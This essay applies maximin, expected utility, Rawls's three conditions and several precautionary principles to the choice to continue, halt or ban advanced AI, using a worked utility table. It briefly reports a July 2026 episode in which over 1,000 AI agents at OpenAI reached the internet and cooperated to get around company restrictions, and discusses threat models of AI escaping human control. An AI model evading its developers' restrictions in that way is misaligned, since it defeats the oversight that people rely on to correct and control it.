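# Maximin and the precautionary principle applied to catastrophic AI risk

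## The choice about advanced AI and two ways of making it

Maximin is the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Precautionary principles are a related family of rules for whole societies. Under them, uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse inaction, and the stronger versions require action. They are usually applied to environmental policy, with climate change and genetically modified crops as standard cases. Both kinds of rule now figure in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence because some researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term *AI catastrophe* covers either outcome.

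Nobody has built the systems that these researchers fear most, so there is no record of how often building them ends badly. A society can guard against the worst case, or it can make its best guess at the odds and weigh the gains against the losses, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

### Continue, halt or ban

Governments and AI companies have roughly three options. They can keep building more capable systems, stop until stated safety conditions are met (a *conditional halt*), or ban such systems permanently.

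Most leading developers favour some form of continuing. Anthropic's chief executive wants to continue at a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it wasn't, he writes, the company would stop. He proposes legislation instead of a pause. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), an article in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams, his proposals include independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. OpenAI takes a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*. It thinks it imperative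 to keep building for the sake of science, medicine and national security, but wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability.

The best-known call for a conditional halt is a statement by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The prohibition would end only once the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unlikely group of signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

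*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. It defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that merely match human cognitive performance across many tasks. Its condition for lifting the pause is easier to meet than the one in the 2025 statement, because a regulator can write rules without scientific consensus that the technology is safe. In December 2026, Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in the session starting in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

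These positions overlap. A company that must prove its safeguards at every threshold will have to stop if it fails, which is effectively a conditional halt. The positions differ mostly in their starting point. Amodei and OpenAI would continue development until a test fails, while the signatories would stop now and wait for a test to succeed.

Those who want to stop now mainly fear that people will lose control of AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that humanity may lose control of the result. The article also gives Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. Campaigners add that people are already losing control. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation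 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an episode in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode, as the bill's sponsors describe it, was far from an extinction event, but it is a case of a leading developer losing track of its own systems.

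### Options, states, outcomes and utility

Decision theorists break a choice like this into parts. The *options* are the courses open to the chooser, who can take only one. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect the result and that she does not control. Here the relevant states are that building more capable AI now is safe or that it is unsafe. Each pairing of an option with a state gives an *outcome*, and a *utility* is a number for how desirable the chooser finds that outcome. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, requires the preferences behind these numbers to be, among other things, complete, so that the chooser can rank any two outcomes, and transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

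A utility scale needs two fixed points, so let 0 stand for extinction and 100 for advanced AI that goes well. An outcome then scores 60 if the chooser would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of AI going well and a 40% chance of extinction. This is a hard judgment for anyone to make, and it is easy to forget that when reading the scores in a table.

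### Risk and uncertainty

The rules the chooser can use depend partly on what she knows about the states. If she knows how probable each state is, as a gambler does at roulette, she faces *risk*. If she can list the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them, she faces *uncertainty*. The economist Frank Knight established this usage in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

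John Maynard Keynes published his own account of probability in the same year. As the philosopher Broad (1922) explained in a review, Keynes thought that a probability has a number only where the possibilities divide into exclusive and equally likely alternatives, which seldom happens outside games of chance. Broad stressed how radical this was. Keynes held that there was often no number to find, while a more cautious writer might say that every probability has a number but people often cannot find it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes a passage in which Keynes says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that life expectancy is only slightly so. Keynes counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, and wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters.

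Many real cases fall between these extremes. Sunstein uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for a case in which the chooser knows only that a probability lies within some range, such as 10% to 20%. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a case of risk, whereas a range of 1% to 99% leaves the chooser about as uncertain as she could be. Sunstein also describes a worse situation, ignorance, in which people cannot even say what the possible harms are. Neither maximin nor its main rival is much help there, because both start from a list of outcomes.

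Some economists think the distinction between risk and uncertainty is a mistake. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein agrees that choices imply probabilities but denies that this settles the matter. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, yet the dogs may still face uncertainty. In an example he borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it.

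The dispute matters for AI because a rule for choosing without probabilities is useful only to people who lack them. If Friedman was right, everyone already has a probability of AI catastrophe, however rough, and ought to use it. Sunstein gives the other side limited support, since he believes that cases of pure uncertainty do arise in regulation but thinks they are "pretty rare".

### Expected utility, maximin and leximin

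*Expected utility* is the standard rule for a chooser who has probabilities. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Peres describes a chooser who starts with a prior probability for each possibility and revises it by Bayes's theorem as new information comes in. An encouraging safety test would therefore count in favour of building AI in proportion to how much it lowered the probability of disaster.

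*Maximin*, which decision theorists associate with the statistician Abraham Wald, requires no probabilities. The chooser compares the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Peres describes the rule as a game against Nature, in which the chooser acts as if Nature were an adversary whose gains are her losses. She need not believe that Nature is hostile or that the worst is likely. Peres notes that maximin is a rule for choosing actions, not a measure of uncertainty.

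Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so how sensible it seems can depend on what the numbers represent. Sunstein imagines one option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another with a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein sees little reason to follow the rule if −6 is barely worse than −5 and 15 is much better than 10, but he finds it far more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

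*Leximin* is maximin with a tie-break. When two options have equally bad worst outcomes, the chooser compares their second-worst outcomes, then, if those are also equal, their third-worst, and so on. When maximin selects a single option, leximin selects the same one.

### The running example

A table with three options and two states is enough to show how the rules work. The letter p stands for the probability that building now is unsafe.

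| Option | Building now is safe | Building now is unsafe | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 − 100p |
| Conditional halt | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 − 30p |
| Permanent ban | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the world proceeds, it gets the full benefits of advanced AI if building is safe, and humanity dies out if building is unsafe. Under a conditional halt, if building is safe, developers eventually meet the safety conditions, and the delay in getting the benefits lowers the value of the outcome by ten points. If building is unsafe, they never meet the conditions, so the halt stays in place and the outcome is worth 60, the same as under a permanent ban.

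These numbers are stipulations, not estimates. A reader who would never accept a 40% chance of extinction in exchange for a 60% chance of AI going well should score the world without more advanced AI above 60. Another stipulation is that nobody builds in secret or lifts the halt early. Amodei would contest this, given his worry about authoritarian states. If the halt failed, its outcome in the unsafe state could fall towards 0, and maximin would no longer give a reason to prefer it.

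**Maximin and leximin.** The worst outcome of proceeding is 0, and the worst outcome of both the halt and the ban is 60. Maximin therefore rules out proceeding and leaves the halt and the ban tied. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are 90 for the halt and 60 for the ban, and so picks the halt. A simpler argument against the ban is that, on these numbers, the halt is never worse and is better if building turns out to be safe.

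**Expected utility.** Proceeding yields 100 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, which comes to 100 − 100p. The halt yields 90(1 − p) + 60p, or 90 − 30p. The halt is the better option when

90 − 30p > 100 − 100p,

that is, when 70p > 10, or p > 1/7. This *switching probability* is about 14%. The figure makes sense without algebra too. Halting costs 10 points if building is safe and saves 60 if it is unsafe, so it is worth doing once the odds of the unsafe state are better than one to six, or one chance in seven.

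On these numbers, the two methods disagree only when p is below 1/7. Above that, expected utility also favors halting. The table can't settle the question for real AI, but Hinton's range of 10–20% includes values on both sides of 1/7. With p at 10%, proceeding is worth 90 and halting 87. At 20%, the figures are 80 and 84. Someone who knew only that p lay in that range would have to settle on a figure before she could use expected utility to decide, whereas under leximin she would halt in any case.

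The methods also respond to different changes in the facts. Suppose delay were much worse, so that the halt in the safe state were worth 61 instead of 90. Leximin would still pick the halt, since 61 beats the ban's 60. But the switching probability would rise from about 14% to about 39%, so someone with p at 20% would now go ahead.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. An expected utility calculation can reflect this, since careful building lowers p, and if p falls below 1/7, going ahead has the higher expected utility in the table. But Amodei also concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and as long as extinction remains possible, maximin assigns careful building the same worst outcome, 0, as reckless building. Supporters of maximin may reply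 that the rule is meant to ignore such differences, since no one can verify that p is as low as the builders believe. Opponents will say that a rule that cannot distinguish careful building from reckless building leaves out most of what matters.

OpenAI's position shows that little of the disagreement is about values. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, so it ranks these two outcomes in the same order as the table. It is still building, which is consistent for someone who maximizes expected utility and thinks disaster is unlikely enough.

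### From the table to a decision about AI

Applying this reasoning to real policy takes five steps, in order. The first is to choose the rule, since the philosopher John Rawls recommended maximin only under three special conditions, and versions of the precautionary principle ask for very different things. The second is to decide which threats count, because anyone who reasons from worst cases can always imagine a worse one, including a disaster that follows from halting. The third is to check whether the rule's conditions hold for AI, by asking how unreliable the probabilities of catastrophe are, how much a halt would give up, and whether a halt would guarantee anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for building advanced AI on the ground that a halt would give up too much. The fourth is to compare the rule with expected utility, which the economist John Harsanyi favored when he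 rejected maximin outright. The last is to set the policy by deciding who must stop, what they must stop doing, and what would let them start again.

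## Rawls's three conditions for choosing by the worst case

In the running example, leximin picks the halt however small the probability of catastrophe is. This may seem too easy. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that choosing by worst outcomes makes sense only in special circumstances, and he tried to say which ones. He was working on a different problem, how people could fairly choose the basic rules of their society.

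### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls looks for the principles of justice that free and rational people would agree on if they started as equals. To make them equal, he imagines them choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows his own class, wealth, intelligence, strength, psychological quirks, or even what he thinks makes a life good. Rawls calls this situation the *original position* and stresses that it is purely hypothetical. It is meant to make the agreement fair, because someone who doesn't know whether he is rich or poor cannot hold out for tax rules that suit the rich.

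The people in the original position, whom Rawls calls the parties, still know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. One requires equal basic liberties. The other allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged is the *difference principle*. The main rival is the principle of average utility, under which institutions should maximize average well-being.

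A party could reach the rival principle by a short argument, which Rawls sets out himself. Suppose she has no idea who she will turn out to be, and treats this as an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of n people with levels of well-being u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, her expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is simply the average. If she maximizes expected utility, she will prefer the society with the highest average, even if some people in it live very badly.

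To resist this, Rawls has to block the step from having no information to assigning equal probabilities. He writes that the veil "excludes all knowledge of likelihoods", so the parties have no basis for judging what their society is probably like or their probable place in it. He adds that their choice must seem reasonable to others, especially to their descendants, whose rights depend on it. A person at the bottom of society might well reject the justification that she had been unlikely to end up there, since it rests on an assumption nobody could check.

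The parties don't know the probabilities of the possible states of their society and cannot even list those states. Rawls concedes that they are "much more in the dark" than a table of numbers would suggest. Their position is close to what Sunstein calls ignorance. For this reason Rawls claims only a relation between his two principles and maximin. He says the principles are those a person would choose for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place", but the parties don't believe in such an enemy, since they should not reason from false premises.

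### The text of the three conditions

Rawls calls maximin an "unusual rule", and his example shows why. A person must choose among three decisions, and the result of each depends on which of three circumstances occurs. The first decision loses $700, gains $800 or gains $1,200. The second loses $800, gains $700 or gains $1,400. The third loses $500, gains $600 or gains $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst loss is the smallest. But if the three circumstances were equally likely, the third decision would gain $300 on average and each of the others about $433, so most people would want a reason to choose the third.

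Rawls thinks three features of a situation can give us reason to choose by the worst case. He took them from the economist William Fellner's book *Probability and Profit* (1965).

1. *Unreliable probabilities.* There must be "some reason for sharply discounting estimates of these probabilities". Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible, or "at best extremely insecure".
2. *Little care for further gains.* The chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum stipend" that maximin secures.
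3. *Unacceptable alternatives.* "The rejected alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept."

Rawls's condition on probabilities is met when there is good reason to put little trust in the figures people name, even if they can name some. The condition on gains refers to a minimum that the chooser "can, in fact, be sure of", so an option that only makes a decent outcome likely does not qualify. The condition on alternatives is that the options the chooser turns down could end in something unacceptable. If the cautious option could too, he has no satisfactory minimum to protect.

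Rawls believes that the original position meets all three conditions to a very high degree. The veil of ignorance leaves the parties little basis for estimating probabilities. His two principles, if they are workable and reasonably efficient, guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum, and the parties may have little reason to try for more. He considers this line of thought "practically decisive" if he can also show that liberty takes priority, because then the parties would not want to trade equal liberties for money. The third condition is that the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. Some people have held that the principle of utility could justify serious violations of liberty, or even slavery, when the benefits to others are large enough. Rawls does not try to establish that it would. The possibility is enough for his argument, since a party who can have the two principles instead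 has no need to run the risk.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

A ship's captain can sail home by a long, safe route or through an uncharted strait that would save a day but may have rocks that would sink the ship. If losing the ship with everyone aboard scores 0 and arriving a day early scores 100, arriving by the long route scores 99, because the day matters little. All three conditions hold here. Under maximin the captain takes the long route, and few sailors would think that choice timid.

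Now suppose that other ships have gone through the strait 20,000 times and two of them have sunk, which gives the captain a good estimate of the danger, about one in 10,000. Maximin still favors the long route, because 0 is worse than 99. But the strait now has an expected utility of 99.99, and people accept dangers of that size all the time for small conveniences. If he followed maximin, he would ignore the most useful information he has.

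Suppose instead that the strait is uncharted, but the ship is carrying medicine to a town in the middle of an epidemic. Many people will die if it arrives a day late, so arriving by the long route scores only 50. That is still better than a shipwreck, so maximin still favors the long route. But the captain now has something important to gain above the minimum. Whether he should try for it depends on how dangerous he thinks the strait is, which maximin leaves out.

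Finally, suppose the ship carries no medicine and the uncharted strait has a soft sandy bottom. At worst, the ship sticks for two days and arrives a day later than it would have by the long route, for a score of 98. A captain who follows maximin takes the long route to avoid this trivial loss, which isn't exactly a mistake but is no more sensible than tossing a coin.

The switching probability helps to explain these verdicts. Let g be what the cautious option costs if the risky one would have gone well, and l what it saves if the risky one would have gone badly. The cautious option has the higher expected utility when pl is greater than (1 − p)g, that is, when

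p > g / (g + l).

In the running example, the captain's g is 10 and l is 60, which gives the switching probability of 1/7 found earlier.

| Version of the case | g | l | Switching probability | What the captain knows about p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1 | 99 | 1% | Almost nothing |
| Reliable probabilities | 1 | 99 | 1% | About 0.01% |
| Much to gain | 50 | 50 | 50% | Almost nothing |
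| Nothing terrible can happen | 1 | 1 | 50% | Almost nothing |

If the chooser cares little for further gains, g is small, and if the alternatives are unacceptable, l is large. Together these push the switching probability towards zero, so the captain no longer needs a good estimate of the danger. He would have to be confident that the danger was below 1% to choose the strait, and nobody can be confident of that about an uncharted strait. Rawls does not make this calculation, but it fits his remark that the three features "work most effectively in combination".

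The same calculation shows that if g is zero, the cautious option is never worse and sometimes better, so a chooser who maximizes expected utility will also take it as long as she gives the bad state any probability at all. The closer the second condition comes to holding perfectly, the less anyone needs a special rule. Maximin makes a difference only where g is small but positive and at least some plausible values of p fall below the switching probability. Rawls noticed a similar convergence in his own theory, writing that reasonable aversion to risk behind the veil might be so great that average utility would in practice come close to the difference principle.

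### How far Rawls thought the rule reached

Rawls, though often read as a defender of maximin, says that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He gives a counterexample in which one option yields 0 in one circumstance and n in another, while a second option yields 1/n and 1 respectively. Maximin always selects the second option, because 1/n is always more than 0. If n is 2, this means giving up a chance of 2 to be sure of at least 1/2, which may be reasonable caution. If n is a million, it means giving up a chance of a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls agrees that the choice becomes irrational at some point as n grows.

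Rawls answers that the difference principle does not apply to such abstract possibilities. He argues that in a real society, equal liberty and fair opportunity prevent such extremes from arising. That may be a good answer for social institutions, but it does not help someone applying maximin to a new technology, where nothing similar limits the possible gains. A defender of the rule would have to rely on the three conditions instead. When n is a million, the chooser plainly cares about the gains, and a millionth is hardly a satisfactory minimum, so the conditions fail and Rawls would not recommend maximin.

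The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin, used as a general rule, would lead to absurd decisions. Rawls later replied that they had never disagreed about this, since he had not proposed maximin for every choice.

"Maximin" can mean either a standard of fairness or a rule for choice under uncertainty, which has made Rawls's position harder to see. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he told economists who had become interested in the standard for income taxation that it and the rule are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the standard did not depend on the rule. The standard compares existing people and gives priority to the worst off, while the rule compares possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. A government could put its poorest citizens first and still take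 well-judged risks. Agreeing with Rawls about poverty therefore does not by itself give someone a reason to halt AI.

In later work Rawls also changed the balance among the three conditions. He described maximin as a rule of thumb that helps the parties organize their thinking, and said that they could do without it. He gave unreliable probabilities a fairly minor role because he preferred to avoid disputes about the nature of probability. The argument now rested on the satisfactory minimum and the intolerable alternatives together. His two principles guarantee everyone a good position in a free society. The principle of utility might take that position away, and a responsible trustee would not gamble with it for extra wealth. The conditions also need not hold completely. If the alternatives are intolerable and the minimum is reasonably good, the probabilities need only be somewhat unreliable.

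Under this later version, opponents of a halt to AI development could not defeat the case for it merely by producing a rough estimate of p. Even if supporters showed that every estimate is worthless, they would still have to show that building more advanced AI could end in something intolerable, that a world without it is good enough to be worth protecting, and that a halt would protect that world.

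### From principles of justice to a policy on technology

The three conditions don't mention justice. They came from economics, and a captain or a government can meet them as well as the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can. One could therefore apply them directly to a choice about technology, without the veil, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner did when he built a version of the precautionary principle from them. But a policymaker who does this has to show that each condition holds in her own case.

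Alternatively, one could keep the veil of ignorance and ask what the parties would want people to do about threats to humanity's survival. Rawls never discussed this question. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that the parties would care a great deal about such threats. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise two capacities that Rawls thought fundamental, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Extinction is the obvious case, but permanent and universal oppression also counts.

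Porter and Gibbons base their argument on the parties not knowing which generation they belong to. The parties must therefore choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and no generation would want its ancestors to have followed principles that endangered its own existence. Porter and Gibbons also cite a remark in which Rawls puts meeting basic needs ahead even of equal liberties, since people cannot use their liberties if those needs are unmet. An existential catastrophe would leave them unmet. The argument does not depend on concern for distant descendants. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. Porter and Gibbons argue that even if the true figure were several times lower, no generation would accept principles that hampered its own efforts to reduce the risk.

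This part of the argument is persuasive, but it does not lead to a halt. Porter and Gibbons use it to question democracy. They argue that voters are often ignorant and irrational and that elections reward short-term thinking, so they doubt that democracies always keep existential risk as low as possible. They conclude that the parties have a significant reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice and to permit experiments with liberal but non-democratic systems. They don't claim that this reason outweighs all others, or that they know which system would do best. But one can doubt whether almost any institution *always* minimizes existential risk, and Porter and Gibbons accept that similar arguments might count against other parts of Rawls's two principles. A party who cared about liberty as much as Rawls supposes would probably ask for better evidence before giving any of it up.

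Caring greatly about extinction is also different from choosing by the worst case. Porter and Gibbons derive a duty for each generation to do "what they reasonably could", which leaves room for weighing costs. The parties may use only well-established, uncontroversial general facts. Porter and Gibbons count the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these, but they say it is still disputed whether misaligned AI is an existential risk at all. The parties could therefore agree that people ought to reduce existential risk but be unable to say anything about AI in particular. In Rawls's scheme, the choice of laws comes after the choice of principles, and a policy on AI would belong to that later stage, when legislators can study the evidence.

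Those legislators could not discount the evidence for the reason the parties do. The parties lack probabilities because Rawls stipulates that they do. He hides their circumstances from them for the sake of fairness, since they could otherwise tilt the rules in their own favor. Test results that show whether an AI system is dangerous don't tilt the rules towards anyone, so it would be strange to ignore them out of fairness. If the probability of AI catastrophe is unreliable, it must be because the evidence is poor. Real choosers do have some evidence, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the estimates of researchers such as Hinton, and they have to judge how good it is.

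Real choosers also know their own situations and, as Rawls observes, can exploit that knowledge. In the case of AI, it matters more for the gains than for the catastrophe. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so nobody could design a policy that spared only himself. But a healthy person who is content with her life may care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, while a patient whose only hope is a cure that advanced AI might find cares a great deal. The condition that the chooser care little about such gains can therefore hold for one citizen and fail for another, and a government needs some way of deciding between them.

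Officials could keep part of the veil of ignorance by setting aside their own age, health and shareholdings while consulting everything known about AI. That would be fairer, but it would not clearly favor maximin, because an official who might turn out to be a patient has a strong reason to care about the gains from AI.

The parties also have the advantage of choosing together, "in one joint act", principles that then apply to everyone. Governments and AI companies choose separately. If one country halts and another does not, the first has not secured the minimum, and Rawls's condition concerns a minimum that the chooser can be sure of.

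One of Rawls's reasons for distrusting shaky probabilities still applies to AI. He thought such distrust especially appropriate when a decision is fundamental and the chooser must justify it to others. Building AI that might kill everyone is such a decision, and people who never agreed to the gamble are entitled to ask what the odds were based on. The less evidence there was, the less convincing the answer will be. Patients could likewise ask a government that had halted AI development why it gave up possible cures because of a danger nobody could measure. The government could reply that a mistaken halt can be lifted, but lifting it would not help patients who died in the meantime.

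## Choosing a version of the precautionary principle

A legislature that accepts Rawls's conditions still needs a rule that officials and companies can follow. The usual candidates are precautionary principles, which all start from the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Part of their appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as the effect of asbestos on the lungs, because nobody had proved the causal link. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

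Some versions of the precautionary principle would let every AI company carry on as it is, and others would stop them all. Someone who says she favors precaution has therefore not yet taken a position on a halt.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) builds on his analysis. The *harm condition* specifies the damage that an activity might do. The *knowledge condition* sets how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the damage. The *remedy* is what they should then do, which can range from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity.

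Changing one part produces a new principle. Suppose the harm is human extinction and the remedy is to stop building more capable AI. If the possibility of extinction is enough to meet the knowledge condition, everyone must stop now. Manson called a rule of this kind the catastrophe principle and argued that it defeats itself, because a precaution might also lead to catastrophe. If the knowledge condition instead requires proof that a system will kill everyone, nobody ever has to stop, because the proof would come only with the disaster. Turner and Hartzell argue more generally that the more evidence a principle requires, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

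### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known weak version comes from the declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. It bars states from citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment. This rules out little more than one bad argument. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions fully complies with the Rio wording as long as he doesn't cite scientific uncertainty as his excuse.

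If the Rio wording is applied to AI catastrophe instead of environmental damage, a developer can't justify proceeding by saying that nobody has proved AI dangerous. But Amodei's case for continuing rests on other reasons, so he could accept the wording and change nothing. A state could also reject a halt under it as not cost-effective. In the running example, whether a halt is worth its cost depends on p, the number in doubt.

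The best-known strong version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. They agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Their statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people affected. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is similar, since it would end only with broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

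Wingspread goes further than Rio because it requires action, but Turner and Hartzell find all three of its parts vague. Any harm to health or the environment sets it off, however slight. The remedy is unclear too, because a "precautionary measure" might mean any of four things:

- *Abstinence* is not doing the risky thing. For AI this is a halt.
- *Prevention* makes the harm less likely, as safety testing might.
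- *Mitigation* limits the damage. A developer could confine a system so that it controls nothing important.
- *Amelioration* repairs the damage afterwards, which is no use against extinction.

A company that tests its models could claim to comply, and a campaigner could reply that only a halt will do. The text is compatible with both readings. Turner and Hartzell consider a revision that requires anyone doing something risky to take the measures they judge most effective. This fails because people can't tell which measures are most effective without understanding the causes, and the principle is meant for cases where they don't. Applied to AI, the revision would also let developers choose the remedy.

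### Gardiner's core principle

In his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot, and with the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second option, and if you had no idea of the odds you would probably agree, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

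Gardiner's *core precautionary principle* calls for precaution only in cases like this one, because it requires that Rawls's three conditions hold and that the threat be realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the principle fits everyday decisions such as buying insurance, as well as climate change, where he thinks the real dispute is whether the conditions hold. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition on gains more strictly, so that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them.

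In the running example, if all the conditions hold, developers must stop, and the state should prefer the conditional halt to a permanent ban because leximin ranks it higher. If any condition fails, the principle does not settle what to do. Showing that people do care about the gains from AI would therefore defeat this argument for a halt, but it would not show that building is acceptable.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel doubts that the principle helps much. He argues that Gardiner's conditions make a decision easy, so several rules that usually disagree with maximin lead to the same choice. The conditions therefore give little guidance on which rule to follow once they are relaxed, and most real environmental decisions involve hard trade-offs. The captain's case supports Steel up to a point, but the principle still makes a difference where caution requires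 giving up little and p might lie on either side of the switching probability.

### Sunstein, Steel and Taleb

Sunstein is better known as a critic of precaution, and in *Precautions & nature* he objects that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. In the mid-2000s, however, he also defended a *catastrophic harm principle*, under which governments should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even when they cannot reliably judge its probability. His reasons were that people neglect unlikely disasters, that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and that officials sometimes face real uncertainty.

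Sunstein describes versions of the precautionary principle that differ in strength, so two ministers could both cite him and disagree about whether to halt AI development. In the mildest version, officials give an unlikely disaster its full weight in an expected-utility calculation. In the running example, they then halt when p is above 1/7. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If officials counted the loss from an unsafe AI as twice its size in the table, they would halt when p is above 10/(10 + 120), or about 8%, and so across the whole of Hinton's 10–20% range. In the strongest version, officials who have no probabilities use maximin and halt whatever p might be.

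Steel tries to connect the scattered ideas about precaution. His most basic requirement is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, which rules out any decision procedure that scientific uncertainty can paralyze. He then adjusts Manson's three parts, which he calls the tripod, to each case. Finally, he asks that the response be proportional to the threat, which he defines with two tests. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

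Suppose a state adopts a version under which any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing human extinction must stop until it meets stated safety conditions. Under the consistency test, the state has to ask whether a halt could also plausibly cause extinction. If it could, this version cannot justify a halt. If not, efficiency favors the conditional halt over the permanent ban, which leaves the world 30 points worse off if AI is safe. But mandatory tests at each threshold of capability, which OpenAI prefers, would sacrifice even less. Someone has to judge whether those tests are a strong enough response to a threat of extinction, and the companies and the campaigners disagree mostly about this.

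Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, and four co-authors set out a stricter version in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. They reserve precaution for *ruin*, meaning total and irreversible harm, such as human extinction, and leave local harms to ordinary risk management. They argue that if an action is suspected of risking global ruin, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents bear the burden of proof.

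The argument rests on repetition. If each of n gambles carries an independent chance r of ruin, the chance of being ruined at some point is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

which approaches certainty as n grows, however small r is. Suppose each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of extinction. A chooser who considered the generations one at a time would always proceed, because 1% is far below 1/7. Yet after 16 generations the chance that humanity had died out would be almost 15%. She would have accepted bit by bit a risk that, on the numbers in the table, she would have refused if she had faced it all at once.

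The calculation assumes that every generation carries the same risk. If developers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never reach 2%. Amodei's objection to comparing AI with a roll of the dice applies here. But Taleb and his co-authors would ask him to prove that the risk is falling, and developers would have to stop until he did.

| Version | What triggers it | What it requires | Result in the running example |
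|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full certainty | Not using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Proceeding is allowed for any other reason |
| Wingspread | Any threat of harm, with some causes unproven | Unspecified precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent | Halt or safeguards, depending on the reader |
| Core precautionary principle | Rawls's three conditions and a realistic threat | The option with the best worst outcome | Conditional halt, or no verdict if a condition fails |
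| Catastrophic harm principle | Possible catastrophe whose probability is hard to judge | Full weight for the disaster, a margin of safety, or maximin | Halt above 1/7, above some lower figure, or at any p |
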